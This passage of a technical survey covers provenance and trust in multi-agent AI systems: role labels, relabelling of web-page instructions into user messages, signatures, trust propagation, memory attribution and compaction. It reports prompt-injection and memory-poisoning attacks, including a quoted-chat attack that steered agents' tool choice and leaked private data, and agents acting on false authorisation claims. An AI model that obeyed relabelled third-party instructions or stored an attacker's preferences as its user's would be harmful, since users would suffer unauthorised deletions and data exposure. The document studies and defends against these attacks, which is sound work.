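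When several agents share one conversation, one agent's lapse becomes part of what the others read. In a pilot analysis, *ATC* (2026) found a correlation of 0.76 between how far agents strayed from their own roles and how far they moved into another agent's. The paper proposes checking each message against its writer's role, and correcting it if necessary, before adding it to the conversation.

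## Passing tasks between agents

Two agents can still use the user and assistant roles if the software assigns the roles separately for each agent. A larger team needs more labels. For example, a coordinating agent may take a person's request, assign parts of it to *subagents* (model instances that receive their tasks from another model instance) and read their reports. The user role then has to cover both the person and any agent that assigns work.

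### How another agent's words reach a model

Adding a name to the role is the simplest way to separate speakers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the Chat Completions interface, lists an optional name on system, developer, user and assistant messages, so the model can distinguish participants with the same role. Tool messages have no name, only the identifier of the call they answer. The name is whatever the developer's software supplies. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has a similar field, but only some model providers use it. OpenAI's newer Responses interface no longer has a name field.

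Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, turns another agent's words into a user message. Its Python version prefixes them with the agent's name and "said:" so the model can still tell who spoke. When an ADK agent calls an agent on another system, ADK sends everything that has happened since the remote agent's last reply. According to ADK's *Class EventConverter*, it rewords other agents' contributions as though a user were recounting them. The agents' names are then ordinary text, so an earlier speaker could have typed them.

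In coding agents, the parent agent's task reaches the subagent as a user message, and the subagent's report normally comes back as a tool result. Anthropic starts each subagent in a fresh conversation unless the subagent is a copy of the current conversation. Only the subagent's final message returns, so the parent may get a short summary of dozens of files it has never read. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, makes the same distinction between the two directions. A coordinating Claude acts as operator or user for its subagents and should treat what they send back as information, not instructions.

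Some software, such as Grida, departs from this pattern by returning a background subagent's result as a synthetic assistant message. The "assistant" label is worse than "tool" here because it presents the report as the parent agent's own earlier output, though the parent didn't write it.

OpenAI's feature for teams of agents comes closest to giving messages between agents a separate role. Each message is its own type of item, with an author and a recipient, and the receiving model gets a text header that names the sender. OpenAI creates the agents and delivers the messages, so the sender's name presumably comes from its service rather than the sending model. Developers can't read these messages because OpenAI encrypts them. In OpenAI's newer Agents interface, coordination items such as a request to close a subagent have typed fields for the sender and recipient. Developers can look up which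 subagent ran a command, but the live record of events may omit what the agents told each other.

Agents run by different organisations often communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025. Each A2A message has one of two roles, user or agent. Google Cloud's *Role* defines the same pair for one of the company's own agent interfaces, where "user" marks a message from the client to the server and "agent" marks one from the server. The role therefore shows which way a message is going, so an agent that asks another for help is a "user". An agent's identity is in its Agent Card, a public description of its name and skills that the provider can sign. But *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) points out that A2A messages and results have no integrity fields of their own, so the receiver can't tell from the message or result itself whether the text was changed later.

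Agents' claims about themselves can also mislead. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that an agent has a reason to exaggerate its quality to attract work, and that choosing agents by unverified scores can give worse results than ignoring the scores.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data, identifies servers rather than speakers. In its 2025 versions, a server sends its name when it connects. Prompts from the server can contain user and assistant messages, but a tool's result has no role until the harness puts it into a message. If another agent is behind the tool, the model receives that agent's words as an ordinary tool result. Both protocols let software attach free-form metadata, and the receiving harness determines whether the model gets any of it.

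| System | How another agent's words arrive | Does the model receive the sender's identity? | What verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | message with an optional name | yes, if the developer fills it in | nothing |
| ADK | user message that retells what the agent said | yes, as ordinary text | nothing, though the framework adds the name |
| Coding agent: task to subagent | user message | not unless the text mentions it | nothing in the message |
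| Coding agent: report to parent | tool result | yes, through the parent's own call | the harness matches the result to the call |
| OpenAI's agent teams | separate item with author and recipient | yes, in a text header | OpenAI's service delivers the message |
| A2A | message with role "user" or "agent" | only if the harness passes it on | login and signed Agent Cards, which cover the service but not the text |
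| MCP | usually a tool result | usually just the tool's name | login to the server, if it requires one |

### One sentence and three agents

Suppose a user asks a coordinating agent to upgrade a reporting tool to version 5, keep all saved reports, and warn the team that the tool will be down tonight. The coordinator has a research agent find out how the upgrade works. The vendor's online guide contains the sentence "Delete the old settings folder before you upgrade." This is sound advice for most customers, but this user's settings folder also holds the saved reports.

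| Where the sentence is | Wording | Role | Immediate sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent's input | "Delete the old settings folder before you upgrade." | tool | web-page tool |
| Research agent's report | "First delete the old settings folder." | assistant | research agent |
| Coordinator's input | the same | tool | research agent, through the tool that runs it |
| Coordinator's next message | "Delete the old settings folder, then install version 5." | assistant | coordinator |
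| Executing agent's input | the same | user | coordinator |

Each label correctly identifies the immediate sender. The tool returned the page, the research agent wrote the report, and the coordinator assigned the task, which is what "user" means for a subagent. No model misread a label, but a sentence from a web page has still moved from the least privileged role to one that agents obey by default, and the executing agent's input doesn't mention the page. The cause is *relabelling*, a change in the role attached to text when a harness copies it into a new message or a new model's input.

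He and colleagues found that agents that refused instructions found in files often followed them once the harness delivered them as user messages.

One argument for leaving the labels as they are is that the coordinator is the right party to name if it has weighed the guide's advice and adopted it. A builder who takes instructions from a site manager doesn't normally ask which manual the manager read. But the executing agent receives the same label when the coordinator has merely copied the advice. Even an adopted instruction should carry no more authority than the user gave the coordinator, and this user asked the coordinator to keep the reports.

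Naming the source in the text would help a little. The research agent could have written that the vendor's guide recommends deleting the folder, and the coordinator could have kept that phrase. Their instructions might even require this, but the attribution would still be lost if any model along the way left it out.

If the harness assigns them carefully, the existing roles can identify a message's immediate sender, but they can't identify the original speaker of text that has passed through several senders, because each message has only one role.

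### A role for agents

A separate agent role would stop an agent's message from being mistaken for the person's. This matters most for approvals. It might also reduce echoing, since a customer's agent would no longer receive the seller's offers as a user's requests. In the upgrade example, the executing agent's input would be labelled "agent: coordinator" instead of "user", which is more precise, but the label still wouldn't mention the web page.

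It is also hard to decide how much privilege the role should have. A subagent has to carry out the tasks its coordinator assigns, but the coordinator shouldn't follow commands in the subagent's report. If both kinds of message have the same role, the model needs another way to tell them apart.

The message types in OpenAI's feature partly address this problem. The instructions OpenAI adds for subagents list new tasks, messages and final answers, while the instructions for the main agent list only messages and final answers. A subagent therefore has no message type for assigning work to the main agent. But the instructions don't specify how much authority each type carries. All agents in the team have the same tools, so a subagent that has read a hostile page can use every tool the main agent can.

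Better labels help only if models respond to them sensibly, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents claims that would justify a protected action, such as an approval for paying an expense. The agent could choose the action, do something safer such as checking the claim, or do nothing. Each of 60 tasks had a version in which the claim was true and one in which it was false, with identical text in both. The researchers varied only what the message showed about its source.

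When the claim was false and unsigned, Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the protected action, Nemotron 3 Super chose it 50% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick chose it 98.3% of the time. Adding a verified identity changed nothing for Claude or Llama. It cut Nemotron's rate to zero, which is an odd response to better evidence about the sender. With the identity added, Nemotron also chose the action much less often when the claim was true. Metadata unrelated to authority raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%, so it may have been reacting to extra fields in general.

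In another of the team's tests, the message showed that the sender was authenticated and had been delegated authority. Claude and Nemotron then acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and their rate of acting on true claims rose by about as much. The text was the same, so they had little way to tell which claims were false. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a verified name as a safety measure in itself, because it can make an agent more likely to act on the named party's mistakes.

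### Keeping the source with the text

A provenance record can hold the full path a piece of text took to reach an agent, which a role leaves out. For the executing agent's task, the record would trace the deletion instruction through the coordinator and the research agent to the vendor's guide, and "version 5" to the user. The agent, or the software around it, could then treat the two halves of the sentence differently.

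Filling in that record is difficult because the harness can identify exactly which texts went into each model call, but not which of them a given sentence came from. It can prompt the model to name the source, but the model may be wrong or under an attacker's influence. It can search for matching text, but this fails when an agent rewords the text. Or it can attribute every sentence to every input, which is safe but very coarse.

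Rewording seems to matter more than the number of agents a message passes through. When Zhu and colleagues changed a message's route but kept its final text fixed, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect on what the last agent did. When intermediate agents could rewrite the message, the route had a large effect on some models. In one setting, GPT-5.4 carried out protected actions based on false claims 33.3 percentage points less often under one route than another, while Llama did so 6.7 points more often. No such effect appeared consistently in three models, so the experiment doesn't identify a safe route.

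*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a record of this kind in chains of five steps. The record keeps each claim separate from its source, its evidence, how well the evidence supports it, and the history of who passed it on. Passing this record preserved the claims' meaning better than passing plain text and led to fewer unsupported additions, whether the chain used one model or a mixture. The framework is meant to keep research summaries accurate, which is easier than deciding whose instructions count. The paper leaves for later work the question of whether the record itself stays intact through a whole chain.

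*AGATE* (2026) describes software that checks each action against both the scope of the user's authorisation and the origin of the material in the action. The paper used a collection of 153 attack chains and reports that the software also blocked some harmless actions. It identifies two weaknesses in content-based checks: agents rewrite values before using them, and they often have good reason to reuse text. In the upgrade example, the executing agent would turn "the old settings folder" into a file path that appears nowhere in the guide, so a search for matching text might not connect the command to the web page.

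*Signed but Not Safe* avoids much of this difficulty by tracking what the *user* said. A model lists the user's requirements, each with a word-for-word quotation from the original request, and software discards any item whose quotation doesn't match or whose requirement isn't in a valid form. In one test, it discarded 10 of 149 items, three for inexact quotations and seven for invalid form. The coordinator's software signs the list, and every receiving agent's software verifies it.

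For the upgrade, the list would include installing version 5 and keeping the saved reports. It couldn't include deleting the folder, because no words in the user's request support that. If the software can check which files a command would remove, it can refuse the deletion for breaking the requirement to keep the reports. The coordinator's message to the executing agent had left out that requirement. The list protects against this omission, which labelling the web page's sentence could not have prevented.

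An exact quotation can still be misread. The paper therefore recommends that the user confirm the list when the stakes are high, or that a second extraction check the first. It also recommends taking requirements only from the user's authenticated input, because text from a web page copied into the request could also be quoted exactly.

### When everything inherits the web page's trust

If the harness can't tell which input a sentence came from, it can give the whole text the trust of its least trusted input, as FIDES does within one agent. A harness could apply the same rule across several agents. For example, if the user's request has trust 1 and a web page has trust 0, text that draws on both gets trust 0.

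| Text | What its writer had read | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's task for the research agent | user's request (1) | 1 |
| Research agent's report | its task (1), upgrade guide (0) | min(1, 0) = 0 |
| Coordinator's task for the executing agent | user's request (1), report (0) | min(1, 0) = 0 |

The executing agent still receives the task under the user role, but the software keeps the trust value of 0 attached to it. The harness can therefore hold the deletion until the user approves it. The rule's main advantage over matching text is that rewording the task does not raise the value.

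The rule is just as strict with legitimate work. "Install version 5" is in the same message, so it also has trust 0, even though the user asked for it. If the coordinator next tells another agent to warn the team about tonight's downtime, that task has trust 0 too, because the coordinator has already read the report. The user must therefore approve the warning as well, although it has nothing to do with the upgrade guide.

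A coordinator's next task is less likely to remain trusted when the coordinator reads reports from more subagents. If each of $n$ subagents has independently opened an untrusted page with probability $p$, the task remains trusted only if none of them has, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. With five subagents and $p = 0.3$, that is $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

A developer can recover some of the loss by changing the order of work. If the coordinator delegates the warning before it opens the report, that task keeps trust 1. Separate agents help because each has its own context, so an agent that receives only the user's words isn't affected by what another agent reads. The harness can also copy the user's request word for word into a new agent's input, with its original trust. But if that agent also receives the report, its actions drop to trust 0. The upgrade can't start until someone decides what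 to do about the folder, so the user will have to answer at least one question.

The May 2026 review *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found eight academic designs that attach trust labels to data, tools or agents and pass the labels along, but none in the production systems or plugins it examined. The review describes such labelling rules as sound but notes that they often mark too much as untrusted. This probably helps explain why the products don't use them, though developers may also doubt that users would understand the labels.

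### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets the receiver check that the holder of a secret key approved a message's exact wording. If the coordinator signed its task, the executing agent's software could rule out forgery or changes in transit. The signature would not show any part the upgrade guide played in the instruction, because the coordinator did write it.

*PCM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. The receiver needs to check the first agent's claims, but a login, a signed Agent Card or a signed web request proves only who is asking. PCM therefore attaches records of the relevant events logged by a party other than the agent. The agents never hold signing keys, so a confused or hostile model can't produce a record for an event that nobody logged.

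Another approach is to restrict what can be signed. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) sorts text into seven categories by source and can sign five of them, each with its own key. These five include the user's explicit words, things the user has confirmed and verified tool results. The software has no function for signing a model's prose or untrusted text from tools. The sentence about the settings folder would therefore stay unsigned until the user confirmed it, however many agents repeated it. The receiver must still check the category, because the software can also sign inferences.

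For longer delegation chains, *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a co-signed graph that records which agent delegated to which. The team ran its prototype on live workflows that used MCP, A2A and language models, and across three zones of Amazon's cloud. These runs show that the records can be made and verified in working systems, but they don't measure how many bad actions the records would prevent.

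Zhu and colleagues put the signature check at the tool. Before it carries out a protected action $x$, software checks that the signatures cover this particular claim and action, that they are recent, and that enough authorised parties have signed. If $\mathcal{Q}_x$ contains every group of signers whose joint approval is sufficient, then the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim approved is

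$$\kappa(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

If one manager can approve an expense, $\kappa$ is 1. If any two of three managers must sign, it is 2. The figure holds only if the signers keep separate keys and honest signers don't sign false claims. Three agents that rely on the same mistaken report could all sign a false claim without any attacker.

In trials with invalid signatures, Nemotron requested the protected action 52.1% of the time and Llama 54.2%. The software carried out none of these requests, but it was designed to block them, so the request rates are more informative. Without the check, these models would have acted on bad authorisation about half the time. In a separate test on Llama alone, a false claim got through when it had valid signatures from a compromised signer, as expected.

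*Signed but Not Safe* also tried a language model as the deciding check, in place of software that verifies the signed requirements. The model cost as much, and the rate of violations it let through under attack was 20.1 percentage points higher. Fixed rules also held up better than a model's judgement under attack in the single-agent results.

Each of these implementations covers part of the path from the web page to the executing agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey published in June 2026, found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance. A useful benchmark would start with an instruction on a web page, pass it through several agents that can reword it, and measure how often the last agent acts on it without authority and how often a legitimate task gets stuck.

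In long tasks, harnesses shorten old text to save space, but a signature covers exact words, so summarising a signed list of requirements invalidates the signature. The harness has to keep the list whole while it condenses everything else.

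## Quoting, summarising and storing conversations

A signature or source label can show who sent a text, but the meaning of some words in it may depend on the speaker. If Ana writes "I prefer aisle seats" and Ben forwards her message, "I" still means Ana. Similarly, the role name "user" in an agent's own conversation means the person that agent serves, but in a chat copied from another agent, it means the person the other agent was serving.

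Text often leaves its original conversation. People forward chats, agents post them online, and harnesses summarise them or save parts for later. A role name that was correct there can then refer to the wrong person, even if no one has changed it.

### Whose preference is it?

Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, describe this as a mapping from roles to principals. Let $\omega(a)$ be the person whom agent $a$ serves, and let $\rho_a$ give the principal that each role name refers to in $a$'s own conversation:

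$$\rho_a(\text{user}) = \omega(a), \qquad \rho_a(\text{assistant}) = a$$

Suppose Ana's agent posts travel tips and quotes a chat in which its user says "I prefer aisle seats". Ben's agent reads the post and saves what it learned. To attribute the preference correctly, Ben's agent has to work out first that Ana's agent published the post, and then that Ana is that agent's user.

| Step | Correct | Incorrect |
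|---|---|---|
| Who published the post? | Ana's agent | Ana's agent |
| Who is "user" in the quoted chat? | $\omega$(Ana's agent) = Ana | $\omega$(Ben's agent) = Ben |
| Stored memory | "Ana prefers aisle seats" | "The user prefers aisle seats" |

Ben likes window seats, but the next time he asks for a flight, his agent books an aisle seat. This happens even though nobody lied and the publisher's label was correct throughout.

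Bu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this mistake. They tested five memory systems, each with six models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. A memory system picks out facts and preferences from an agent's conversations, stores them, and adds relevant ones to later inputs. On a simulated social network for agents, the attacker's agent posted a quoted chat in which its own user preferred a tool the attacker controlled. Metadata naming the publisher stayed attached to every post, including during storage and retrieval by the memory system.

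The victim's agent read the posts and then handled 500 ordinary requests, such as checking the weather, with ten similar tools to choose from. In a harder version, the attack counted as a success only if the agent also passed private data to the attacker's tool. The researchers compared the quoted chat with three existing attacks.

| Attack | Steered the choice of tool | Also obtained private data |
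|---|---|---|
| Promotional tool names and descriptions | 59.5% | 7.0% |
| Exaggerated praise, with criticism of rival tools | 74.0% | 8.3% |
| Text disguised as a trusted source, such as the victim's user | 69.0% | 47.6% |
| Quoted chat | 92.4% | 69.6% |

An agent with no preference would send each tool about 10% of the requests. In a control without memory, no tool got more than 32% in any category. The two GPT-5.6 models differed from the average. Exaggerated praise steered their tool choice better than the quoted chat in nine of ten combinations, and the quoted chat obtained private data from them only 18% to 66% of the time.

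The stored memories show why the attack works. In the three systems the team examined closely, 76% to 99% of the entries containing the attacker's preference assigned it to the victim's user and didn't mention the attacker. When an entry assigned the preference correctly, the agent chose the attacker's tool only 8% to 9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In A-MEM, one of the systems, some entries named the attacker's agent as the source but still treated the preference as the victim's user's, and with those entries the attack succeeded 90% of the time. Naming the source therefore helps little if the memory has the wrong *owner*, the person whose preference it is.

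Quotation seems to make the mapping hard. Mem0, another of the systems, assigned a user's preference correctly 95% of the time when a post reported it without quoting a chat, up from 18% when the post quoted one. The problem also extends beyond the words "user" and "assistant". Other formats that referred to the publisher's "owner", which is also a relative word, still steered tool choice 51% to 100% of the time.

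### Memory with several speakers

Memory systems have trouble telling people apart even when nobody is attacking the system. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) generated long workplace conversations among many people and asked questions on behalf of particular members. The right answer can depend on who asks. For example, "token" means a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs security systems.

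The best of five memory systems answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. BM25, a standard keyword search over the original messages, scored 43.2% and beat the other four. The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a search-based agent had failed to answer. This selection should have put keyword search at a disadvantage.

They blame the way these systems write memories. Most use a person's identifier to keep each user's store separate, but don't use it to record who said what in a shared conversation. The systems also tend to resolve contradictions by overwriting the older statement. If Ana wants to launch in May and Ben wants June, memory should keep both facts, but a system built for one user may treat Ben's message as a correction of Ana's.

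The memory systems in that test used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, to write their memories. Newer models don't seem to solve the problem. In *SpeakerMem-R1*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two models from 2026, and the three existing memory systems they included still did much worse than keyword search.

Zheng and colleagues built a system that gives each stored fact both a source and an owner. For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob. The system also keeps every original message with its speaker's name. On GroupMemBench, it scored 47.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against 44.6% for keyword search, but only 42.7% with GPT-5.6-Luna, against 46.2% for keyword search. On two other group-chat benchmarks, it beat the strongest existing method by 9 to 12 points with DeepSeek.

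Removing either the original messages or the structured facts lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. These comparisons don't isolate the source and owner fields, so it is unclear how much those fields contributed. The system also has to be given a reliable list of participants and the sender of each message.

### What a summary leaves out

When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the harness usually replaces it with something shorter. Developers call this *context compaction*. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a compactor $C$ that turns the history $H$ of user and assistant messages into a new context $C(H)$, which the model receives from then on.

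If the harness replaces the conversation history with a prose summary in one message, the whole summary has a single role. The model can then distinguish "the user asked for this" from "a web page recommended it" only if the summary's text includes the source of each request or recommendation.

Summaries also tend to drop the user's rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested the coding agent OpenCode and found that about one of a task's three rules was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times more often than specifications of what to build. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule the user typed may exist only in the conversation.

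*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from the test suite that *Lost in Context Compaction* introduced. Compactors kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, while extracting the constraints separately and pinning them preserved most. Harnesses can also shorten a history by replacing old tool results with placeholders, which leaves the remaining messages and their roles intact. On a standard set of programming tasks, this method worked as well as summarising and cost less.

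A claim can gain authority when software stores it in long-term memory. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a third party's report that is stored as "The user lives in Seattle". A later agent may then update the user's profile, although the user never said this.

One study used 350 pairs of conversations to test whether claims gain authority when a system writes them to memory. In one version of each pair, the user stated a claim. In the other, the same claim came from a tool or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. The study tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some of the claims the user hadn't adopted gained authority. The remaining combination avoided the error only by storing none of those claims.

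On average, the systems dropped the unapproved claim 74.0% of the time, stored it with its limits intact 8.2% of the time and stored it with too much authority 17.8% of the time. So about two thirds of the stored claims had gained authority. The proportion was similar when Zhan and colleagues told the models which claim to keep, but it fell to about 12% when they also told the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement.

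They then gave agents the stored memories directly and varied how each memory recorded its source.

| Content of the memory | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source described in prose | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Agents that received only the claim acted on it about equally often whether or not the user had authorised it. Describing the source in prose helped a little, but a separate label helped far more.

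Software can produce such labels automatically. In a full test, a model identified the message that supported each memory, and code turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the share of authorised tasks completed stayed at about 40%. In 94 of the 350 authorised cases, the memory writer had omitted the necessary fact, and a label can't restore it. In at least 116 others, the task failed although the fact was in memory.

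This method might also have protected Ben. If his agent had read Ana's post through a tool, code that relies on the enclosing message's role would have marked the preference as unendorsed, whatever role names the quotation contained. But none of the benchmark's seven kinds of case includes a quoted chat, and the model that looks for the supporting message could make the same mistake as the memory systems.

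A label also depends on careful writing. *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (Miao, Zhu and Jiang, 2026) found this in a much narrower setting. An English speaker can write "I was exhausted" without revealing their gender, but a Spanish note has to choose between "agotado" and "agotada". Anyone who reads only the note can't tell whether the speaker stated their gender or the grammar required one. Models recovered 90% of the stated details from the original messages but only 34% from the notes.

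Miao and colleagues told the note-writer to use a double form, "agotado/a", when the message gave no gender, and told the reader to treat a single form as a stated fact. This improved the overall score on all five models, and it worked best when both sides knew the convention. But teaching a model to trust a label can do harm if the label is often wrong. The smallest model often forgot the double form, and the reader then asserted a gender 36.7% of the time when the message had left it open, up from 2.3% with ordinary notes. An automatic check that corrected doubtful notes before the software deleted the original message lowered this only to 27.0%.

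### Recovering the author afterwards

Software can try to trace a statement back to its source only if the harness has kept the original transcript. Ordinary attribution methods look for the earlier text that most influenced the statement. In a long conversation, they often stop at the agent's own restatement of something it read. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this failure provenance collapse. Its method repeats the search from each restatement until it reaches a message from outside the model, and follows each tool result back to the call that requested it. With four open models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

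*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which both the logs and the agents' names are gone. It uses a form of watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in generated text. Each agent has its own secret key. As the agent writes, software uses the key and the preceding text to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less.

An auditor who holds all the keys can later score the text. Let $x_j(a)$ be high when agent $a$'s key favoured token $j$. The average over a window of $w$ tokens is

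$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

If a passage averages 0.30 with the researcher's key and 0.02 with the coordinator's, the researcher probably wrote it. The auditor looks for sharp changes in the leading agent's margin to find where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

In teams of four to six agents, all using Llama-3.1-8B, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two ordinary watermarks, adapted to give each agent its own key, assigned 74% to 84% correctly. Language models guessing from the text alone got less than a third right. The signal had no significant effect on accuracy in two mathematics tests.

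Nian and colleagues also tried to identify which agent had caused a team to fail. With the names removed, existing methods found the right agent at most 4% of the time. Recovering the names from the signal raised this to 22–24%, compared with 33–54% when the signal was present and the names had never been removed.

The method requires every agent to cooperate and the auditor to hold the right keys, and the tests didn't cover attempts to forge or erase the signal. Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five points, even though the researchers gave the auditor the true boundaries between agents. The method worked best with a window of 64 tokens, so a one-line quotation is probably too short to identify.

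The signal would not solve Ben's problem, because it identifies the agent that generated the words. If Ben's agent writes "The user prefers aisle seats", the signal points to Ben's agent, and the words Ana typed never had a signal. An auditor could find out which agent wrote the memory but not whose preference it describes.

### Names, owners and nested quotations

A memory system could store a named principal instead of a role, since the right person is easier to record when the memory is written than later. "Ana prefers aisle seats" means the same thing in any conversation, but the meaning of "the user prefers aisle seats" depends on who the user is.

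Asking a memory system to record an owner for each entry doesn't ensure that it names the right person. Bu and colleagues had three systems mark each entry as belonging to "my owner" or "other". Mem0 assigned 92.4% of the attacker's preferences to its own user, and the other two did so every time. The systems had evidently misidentified the owner, not just failed to record the right one properly.

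The results improved when software supplied the names. Before the content, the researchers added a reminder with the names of the current user and the publisher. In it, they explained that quoted roles referred to the publisher's own conversations, and asked the model to identify the owner of each preference or answer "unknown". The table shows how often the attack steered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choice of tool with this reminder in place.

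| Memory system | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.2% | 6.4% |
| LangMem | 97.6% | 11.8% |
| Hindsight | 79.6% | 31.8% |
| Mem0 | 98.4% | 54.6% |
| MemOS | 98.8% | 57.3% |

On A-MEM and LangMem, the attack did no better than chance. The researchers used the other three systems through their makers' interfaces, so they may have had less control over how those systems write memories. The test was a single run of 110 requests per system. It doesn't show which part of the reminder helped, or whether the agents still remembered their own users' preferences properly.

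A more thorough solution would keep a quoted conversation as a typed object inside the message that contains it, with its own list of participants. For Ana's post, the outer object would name Ana's agent as publisher, and the inner one would record that "user" means Ana and "assistant" means her agent. Software would look up each role name in the participant list of the innermost conversation containing it, much as a programming language looks up a local variable. If that list were missing, the software would return "unknown" and never default to the reader's own user.

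*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Its system stores original passages, search cues and factual claims as separate types, and every claim must point to the passage that supports it. On BEAM-100K, a test of memory for long conversations, it averaged 48.3 points, against 40.7 for the next best system. But a claim can point to the right passage and still be wrong about who "user" refers to in it, and the system has no separate list of participants for a quoted chat.

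| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Ask for the owner, without supplying names | failed in Bu and colleagues' probe |
| Supply the names and ask for the owner | cut the attack's success from 94% to 32% on average |
| Store named sources and owners | tested on group-chat questions, with mixed results, but not against quoted chats |
| Add an authority label based on the message's role | stopped every unauthorised action in one full test, without quoted chats |
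| Keep quoted chats as nested objects | apparently no direct test |

Nested objects also work only if someone recognises the quotation. A platform with a "share conversation" button can record the participants itself, but a chat pasted as plain text has no reliable boundaries, and its publisher can misstate who took part. Restricting the owner field to a list of known people would prevent invented owners, but someone could still choose the wrong person from the list. This restriction is similar to the way some agents accept only type-restricted answers from untrusted text.

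Software also cannot always assume that a quoted user is somebody else. Ben might paste in an old chat he had with a different assistant so that his new agent can learn his preferences. The "user" in that chat is Ben, but the agent has to ask him to confirm this unless the old service can.
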